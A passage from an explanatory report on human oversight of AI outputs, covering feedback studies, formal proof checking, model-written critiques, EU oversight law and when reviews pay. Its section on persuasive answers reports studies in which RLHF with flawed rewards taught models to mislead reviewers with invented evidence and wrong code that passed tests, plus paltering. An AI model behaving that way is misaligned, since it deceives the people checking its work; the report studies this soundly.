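The evidence that feedback helps is limited. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, and its interval ranges from a modest loss to a moderate gain. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that made a gain more likely. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other known differences one at a time, but only a controlled experiment could show that feedback caused them. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated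 factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release on the study, says nobody yet knows how well the findings apply to generative AI.

Even if feedback helps reviewers, many will not get it. A programmer may find out within minutes that a correction was wrong, while a doctor may wait months for a patient's outcome. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether release would have been safe. Employers could have reviewers practice on old cases with known outcomes, though that will help less if the AI's mistakes have changed since.

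### Recent experiments in which the combination won

Conversation with an AI may give people another way to test its answers. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 71 per cent of the time. People who used GPT-4o gained an estimated 24 percentage points and did better than the model alone. Those who used a small Llama model gained 16 points, although that model alone was right only 39 per cent of the time.

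The researchers applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. They did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved 21 to 38 per cent of the gain they would have made by always choosing the answer of whichever was right, the person or the AI. The comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation, because the two experiments used different people, questions and AI systems. Both language models in the newer data are far weaker than current ones, so people had more errors to correct.

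Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a gain in a different kind of task. In a classroom game, 69 participants ordered stock for a shop over many periods, trying to meet demand without paying to store unsold goods. A standard formula suggested each order, and in some games a language model revised the suggestion. The scores measure profit, with higher numbers better:

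| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision with the model's advice beat the better of the two separate approaches by about 10 per cent. The experiment had several conditions that most earlier ones lacked. Participants saw the actual demand after every order, so they could learn how good the advice was. They read the model's reasoning along with its recommendation. They could also adjust an order slightly, whereas someone reviewing a yes-or-no answer can only accept or reverse it.

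People's changes to the model's recommendations were most useful where the recommendations left something out. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The model sometimes corrected for this and sometimes followed the formula. In the later periods, people often ordered more than the model recommended, which made up for the missing stock. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand and to the seasons when people buy blazers.

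The experiment used only three products, and Baek and colleagues' separate estimates of the average benefit to individuals were clearly positive for only one of them. They calculate that at least 30 to 60 per cent of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. The "person alone" in this comparison also had the formula's advice, which makes the gain more impressive than one over unaided people.

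The person's role affected the result as much as having a person involved at all. Participants whose only role was to guide the model every four periods scored no better than those who worked without the model, and slightly worse than the model alone. They could notice a missing delivery or a jump in demand, but had to wait for the next pause to tell the model and then rely on it to act on what they wrote.

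## Judging work that is beyond the reviewer's expertise

Many of the reviewers described so far could have done the work themselves, given enough time. As AI systems take on harder tasks, reviewers will increasingly have to judge work they could not have produced. How well they can do this depends largely on how much easier an answer is to check than to find.

### The gap between checking and doing

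A completed sudoku takes about a minute to check, however long it took to solve. A legal memo claiming that no court has ever ruled against its position is much harder to check, because the reviewer has to repeat the search. Most professional work falls in between. In OpenAI's GDPval test, reviewing a model's output took about 27 per cent as long as doing the task. If that ratio held for longer tasks, work that would take an expert 160 hours would need about 43 hours of review.

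A better model therefore doesn't always make the reviewer's job harder. A reviewer can keep up with problems far beyond their own ability if the answers are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. When checking means repeating the search, as with the memo, review takes longer as the task grows, and a reviewer who lacks the skill to repeat the search can't check the work at all.

### A counterexample that is quick to check

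The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture implied that such a map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

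On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The map turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

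first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who knows school algebra can check that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second of these points, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first new number is:

(−1/2)³ × 13/2 + (−3/2)² × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

The other step is to calculate the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the whole check "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new.

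Finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a typical map of this kind is a polynomial with up to 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which have to vanish. The map's three formulas have at most 120 coefficients each, so there are far more conditions to meet than coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example.

The quick check shows that the conjecture is false but not why. Mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation afterwards, and Tao rebuilt it with simpler tools in his post, though he still has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for one of the steps. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject the claim can stop after checking the arithmetic, but someone who wants to apply the idea to another problem also needs to understand the explanation.

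### What a proof checker does

Many theorems are claims that something is always true, so no single example can prove them. A reader has to follow an argument that may run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong step can invalidate it. A proof checker such as Lean can check the steps instead. A person or an AI system writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and Lean rejects the proof unless every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and rules of logic.

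People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses its standard type of whole numbers, which includes zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as properly written.

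That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone restricted the numbers to positive ones but accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a. The statement would then be obviously true, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. A reader who saw only "Fermat's Last Theorem, checked in Lean" would be badly misled.

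Lean itself could also be faulty. Xena mentions a past soundness bug, a flaw that could let the checker accept an invalid proof. Checking a result in a second, independent system reduces this risk. Ramos and colleagues verified the Jacobian counterexample in Isabelle, another proof checker, and Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement.

### A checked proof that still went to experts

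Quantum Yang-Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In 2026, OpenAI used AI to produce such a proof, written so that Lean could check it, and gave it to a committee of five experts in mathematics and physics.

The experts were still needed because a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but not "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", as the committee explained in its statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described their task as checking that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal argument.

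The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang-Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Without people who knew what the theory had to satisfy, a valid proof of a weaker theorem could have been mistaken for the full result.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean checks only whether one statement follows from others, so judging credit requires a reviewer who knows the literature.

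The Yang-Mills result took more expertise to judge than the Jacobian counterexample, mainly because its statement is harder to interpret. The Jacobian counterexample involves points, polynomials and a determinant, so there is little room for doubt about its meaning. A theorem about Yang-Mills theory depends on definitions of a quantum field theory and of what makes one a Yang-Mills theory. A mistake in either definition could change the theorem without making the proof invalid.

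Expert review also took time, and many people criticised the committee for withholding the material while checking it. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that in early November the committee hoped to release the Lean version within a week, but that another 1,147 pages would have to wait. On 25 November the committee released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew of. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short, fixed delay would be valuable, but said that the group applying such a policy should not also set it.

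### When the statement itself is thousands of lines long

A formal statement can be too long to check at a glance. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Lean's main library. Experts have carefully checked that library, but it doesn't yet contain all the definitions the statement needs.

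The same difficulty arises with a Lean proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. At a hypothetical 100 lines an hour, someone could read those definitions in 56 hours, while reading all the code would take at least 2,500. Lean therefore saves a lot of work, but 56 hours of expert reading is still a substantial review. By mid-November, the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

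Xena considers the existence of the proof to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense if most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false by leaving a group off the list, just as including zero made Fermat's Last Theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the checked code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but readers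 may be misled if they take "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked in Lean". Xena has no reason to expect the papers to fail the remaining checks, but says that nobody has yet done them systematically.

Even running the checker can be difficult. When Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which completed the job. An outside reviewer without such a machine would have had to trust the company's result.

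### Answers that persuade without being right

Business plans and medical opinions have no equivalent of a proof checker, so people judge them partly by how convincing they seem. A model trained on these judgements may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

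The reviewers were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and ten students experienced in Python programming. They had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so reviewers couldn't finish a typical passage and had to rely heavily on the model's argument. When judging programs, they could run the code and write their own tests.

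The team trained the question-answering model once with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments and once with one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, there were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

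| Training | Change in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, reviewers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. Depending on the setup, between 71 and 90 per cent of reviewers made more errors after the models were trained, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

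The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed all the reviewers' tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

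Later work has cast doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially open to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims.

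They did not rerun every experiment, so their work doesn't settle whether RLHF can have this effect. It also doesn't change the finding that reviewers accepted the original models' wrong answers much more often after training. The 2024 study therefore still shows that a badly designed reward can produce answers that fool reviewers, but it is weak evidence about how often standard training does so.

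*Machine Bullshit* (2025) partly supports the disputed result, using a different setup. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80 per cent. In a marketplace scenario, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The experiment did not test whether reviewers could tell right answers from wrong ones, so it does not replicate that result.

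A tool that detects deception inside the model would make the reviewer's expertise less important. Wen and colleagues tested one that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at identifying faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately sabotaged, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF.

### Critiques written by a model

Another approach is to use a model to flag possible faults for a person to check. This can help because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. For example, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a program meant to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The program checks whether the file's location starts with those characters. The paper's critic model, CriticGPT, flagged that a folder with a similar name could pass the check. A reviewer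 might easily overlook this, but once it has been flagged, they can test it in a few seconds with a folder called "/safedir2".

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than those who worked alone. They also found the intended flaw 50 per cent more often in summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading.

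Most of the flaws that assisted reviewers reported came directly from the model. They took about as many flaws from it as unassisted reviewers found in total, and added only about half as many of their own. They may have had less left to find, or they may have stopped looking sooner, like the breast-screening readers who searched less where the AI had marked nothing.

McAleese and colleagues then tested critiques of code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. They trained CriticGPT with RLHF on contractors' ratings of critiques. For comparison, other contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each.

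CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. But the models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone. They reported fewer invented bugs than the model did, but more than people working without help. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false problems, not by finding additional real ones.

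In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second annotators who saw no critique substantially lowered the rating of only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much critiques help people see problems, because the first group contained only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted a persuasive but mistaken critique. Even so, the test found hundreds of errors that the first annotators had missed, mostly in tasks that did not involve code, although the critic had been trained on code.

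### The cost of invented problems

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to contain false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would help annotators most. Part of the answer depends on how long it takes to check each comment:

minutes per real problem = minutes to check a comment / share of comments that are real

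Critiques are most useful when faults are fairly common, or when the reviewer can skip most of the comments. Suppose each comment takes five minutes to check. If half the comments identify a real problem, the reviewer spends 10 minutes for each one found. CriticGPT, in its usual setting, made about four comments per answer. If it did so for every answer, but only one answer in ten had a fault and a single comment identified it, only one comment in 40 would identify a real problem, and each would take 200 minutes to find. McAleese and colleagues found that starting with the answers whose critiques scored highest on their reward model increased the chance of catching a problem and reduced the number of invented ones.

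A reviewer who believes an invented problem may also make a false override. This risk is greatest when the reviewer lacks the expertise to check the comment, and the contractors sometimes did not know the software libraries involved. Berger and colleagues' 2026 analysis found that explanations from an AI system were associated with worse team performance when people received no feedback on their decisions, which suggests caution. A comment that comes with a test the reviewer can run is safer than one that only sounds plausible.

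Asking a model for a critique also doesn't guarantee a useful one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, generic checks, such as asking the coding agent to check its own work, served programmers poorly. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques but still seemed to have relevant knowledge that their critiques left out. A model could often identify an answer as flawed without explaining the flaw to a person.

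Both OpenAI studies used planted flaws to measure what reviewers and critics missed. But planted bugs differ from a model's natural mistakes, and the 2024 study used short code, with no multi-file projects. McAleese and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models. They warn that critics could replace some human biases with new ones, which would affect every annotator who used the same critic.

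## Legal duties to keep a human reviewer

An organisation can't always remove reviewers who don't improve its decisions, because the law may require a person to be involved. The most important laws here are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. The AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them.

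### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal is a typical example. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

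Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. If an employee approves each refusal, a lender can argue that software did not decide alone and that Article 22 therefore gives the applicant no rights. But under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the employee considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

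In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused one applicant, who then asked SCHUFA for details of the calculation. SCHUFA withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that it only supplied a score, while the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, since the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

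After this ruling, having an employee who nearly always follows a score may not take the process outside Article 22. But the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because a careful reviewer would agree with an accurate system most of the time.

The EU may soon loosen this rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, restored the prohibition but widened the contract exception in practice, because full automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have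 made the decision. Member states agreed their common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A few days later, Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament did not yet have a position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main rule on human review is Article 14. It covers high-risk systems, which include many that companies and authorities use for hiring, credit and public benefits, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

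- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if both people tend to make the same mistakes. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest.

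Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a high-risk system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They remain free to organise their own staff and resources. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the text does not make this explicit.

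The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, the only cognitive bias it mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is the right thing to require. They also point out that the deployer, not the provider, controls some causes of the bias, such as workload. The trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI supports their doubt about requiring awareness.

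These duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from the European Parliament and Council of the EU, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

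| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on the new dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A bank could therefore put a credit system into service in November 2027 and keep it, largely unchanged, without ever meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The amending law also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations now only have to take measures that help employees learn about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough.

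### How a required review becomes nominal

A review is nominal if the reviewer's approval has almost no chance of changing the outcome. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) names a lack of time, evidence or authority as causes. A reviewer with two minutes for a 40-page file can't read it. One who sees only the system's score and case summary has nothing to check them against. One who needs a manager's permission to refuse but not to approve will learn to approve.

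*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The shortage of time led to lenient decisions rather than a backlog, which a manager would have seen.

Naito also shows why an organisation may not notice the decline. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 cases a month, 5 per cent of which contain an error, and catch 60 per cent of the errors. They catch 30 and miss 20. If the caseload triples and their catch rate falls to 16 per cent, they catch 24 and miss 126. Managers who count only the errors caught will see a slight fall and could conclude that the system has improved.

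The best-known case involves the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a process called PxDx. Software compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute per claim.

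Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It described PxDx as a simple code-matching tool that does not use AI and speeds up payment for routine tests. It also said that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. But that does not explain what a doctor can examine in 1.2 seconds, and patients whose claims Cigna rejected could still have to pay the bill. The case remains relevant to AI, since a doctor who signs a batch of rejections unread would do the same with a more sophisticated system.

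Targets can have the same effect even when reviewers have enough time. Ross and Herman reported in STAT in 2023 that naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need in a rehabilitation facility. Managers told staff to keep actual stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Even if the target applied to a worker's average, a longer stay for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and that coverage decisions followed the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme. Even if that was the formal policy, the target could still have discouraged staff from departing from the prediction.

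These are American cases, so the EU rules did not apply to them. Article 14 would probably not have prevented the naviHealth target, because a worker can have the formal power to override a system and still be penalised for using it. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) makes this complaint about workplaces in general. Article 26 requires reviewers to have "authority", which offers a better basis for a challenge if regulators look at what happens to people who use that authority.

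### Whether the rules protect bad systems

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be "meaningful". All assumed that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which Green considers contrary to most of the evidence. An agency can answer concerns about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output. The policy makes the algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official when it fails.

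The strength of Green's objection depends on how accurate officials are without the algorithm. In a hypothetical case, an algorithm for benefit claims is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and officials who review its output reduce this to 8 per cent. A legislature that would have rejected the algorithm on its own approves it because officials will check the results. If officials working without the algorithm made errors in 6 per cent of cases, the promise of review has led to more errors. If they made errors in 12 per cent, claimants are better off and the objection is much weaker.

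Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly is stronger than the evidence that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad algorithms. Some agencies would probably have bought the same systems anyway and used them without any review. But the belief that a human reviewer is a sufficient safeguard does seem common. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

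Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. This process would be slower than appointing a reviewer, and an agency might have to run its own experiments, since results from one setting often don't carry over to another.

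### The person nearest to the failure

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system, such as a human reviewer, can take the blame when something goes wrong, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

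One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed the command to close the valve, not its actual position, so the operators believed the valve was shut. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators received much of the blame, although the design of the control room had misled them.

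A nominal reviewer's name is on the decision, but someone else chose the system, the caseload and the information on the screen. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. This can suit an employer, because disciplining one reviewer is cheaper than withdrawing a system or hiring enough staff.

### Someone to appeal to

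A human reviewer can be worth having even if the error rate stays the same. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, gives three reasons for human oversight: correcting errors and bias, accountability, and the ability to respond to a person's circumstances with empathy. Only the first depends on reviewers being more accurate than the system. The second matters because an AI system can't be sued, dismissed or summoned to explain itself in court. The article concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

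Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan because the applicant's income fell last year, when they were on parental leave. A named employee can hear the explanation and either reverse the refusal or give reasons for upholding it, which the applicant can take to a court. The chance to be heard and to challenge the decision would matter to the applicant even if employees' reversals were wrong as often as they were right. In a 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, the EU Court of Justice strengthened this kind of challenge by holding that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated process used their data to reach a result.

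This defence supports a reviewer who can explain and reverse decisions, but not one who signs them in batches. It also favours review on request, which would take far fewer hours than approving every case. However, few people request a review. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal when it added one test to its PxDx list. If people with wrongly rejected claims were no more likely to appeal than others, about 95 per cent of the mistakes would stand.

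An organisation can also hold a reviewer accountable without making them take the blame when the system fails. It can name an employee to answer questions about a decision and still bear the liability itself, since it controls the conditions under which the employee works.

### Testing whether reviewers can stop an error

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by its results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. They add that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. A test should therefore follow an error all the way to the outcome:

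share of errors stopped = share noticed × share of those reported × share of reports acted on in time

If reviewers notice 70 per cent of errors and report 80 per cent of those, and managers act in time on half of the reports, the organisation stops 28 per cent of errors. Training reviewers to notice 90 per cent of errors would raise that to 36 per cent, while having managers act in time on every report would raise it to 56 per cent. Testing only the reviewers' eyesight or expertise would miss the larger problem, which is that managers act in time on too few reports.

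Airports already test whether required reviewers notice threats. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. An organisation could plant errors among a reviewer's ordinary cases, under the usual deadlines and targets. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60 and 78 per cent. The test should also count how often reviewers override correct decisions, because otherwise they could pass by rejecting everything.

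Planted errors may be easier to recognise than real ones, and reviewers who expect a test may be more careful than usual. Regular, unannounced tests reduce the second problem because the extra care becomes routine. Written reasons can provide further evidence of careful review. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words, which would make it harder to approve a batch unread, though a reviewer could have a chatbot write the justification.

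The AI Act leaves room for such tests because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" and instructs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers to account. A test would give reviewers some of the power they lack if a failure forced the organisation to reduce caseloads, change its targets or withdraw the system, but it would create another moral crumple zone if the organisation could simply discipline the reviewer.

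## Choosing which cases people review

Where the law doesn't require a person to approve every case, an organisation can use deferral, a rule that lets an AI system handle some cases alone and sends the rest to a person. The work this saves depends on how well the rule identifies the cases that need a person.

### When a review is worth its cost

Deferral applies the earlier test for slow review to each case separately. A case should go to a person if the average loss that review prevents is greater than its cost:

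chance of error × damage × catch rate > cost of review

Suppose an error does $1,000 of damage, a reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors and a review costs $20. Review then pays if the chance of error is above:

20 / (1,000 × 0.7) = 2.9 per cent

If an output has a 5 per cent chance of error, review prevents an average loss of $35. At 1 per cent, it prevents only $7. The chance of error above which review is worthwhile depends on the damage an error would do, and is 0.29 per cent if an error costs $10,000 and 29 per cent if it costs $100. A system that defers the outputs with the lowest confidence scores, regardless of what an error would cost, will therefore send people some of the wrong cases.

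Reviewers also make false overrides, so the full rule subtracts the damage they do:

chance of error × damage × catch rate − chance the output is right × false override rate × damage of a false override > cost of review

If the reviewer wrongly changes 1 per cent of correct outputs, and each wrong change also does $1,000 of damage, the threshold rises from 2.9 to 4.2 per cent. If the reviewer wrongly changes 5 per cent, the threshold rises to 9.3 per cent. The cost of review should include the delay to other cases.

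### Estimating the chance of error

The chance of error is often the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A developer can prompt the model to rate its confidence, look at the probability it assigned to the words in its answer, or run it several times and check whether the answers agree. The choice of method can determine whether deferral saves any work. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) tested diagnostic agents, requiring at least 98 per cent of the diagnoses accepted without review to be correct. Agreement between five runs met that target while letting 61 per cent of cases skip review by clinicians, but word probabilities let none skip it.

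If every error does the same damage, a score only has to rank cases correctly, with fewer errors at higher scores. If the damage varies, the rule for choosing cases has to multiply the damage by an actual probability of error.

### Two agents with almost the same accuracy

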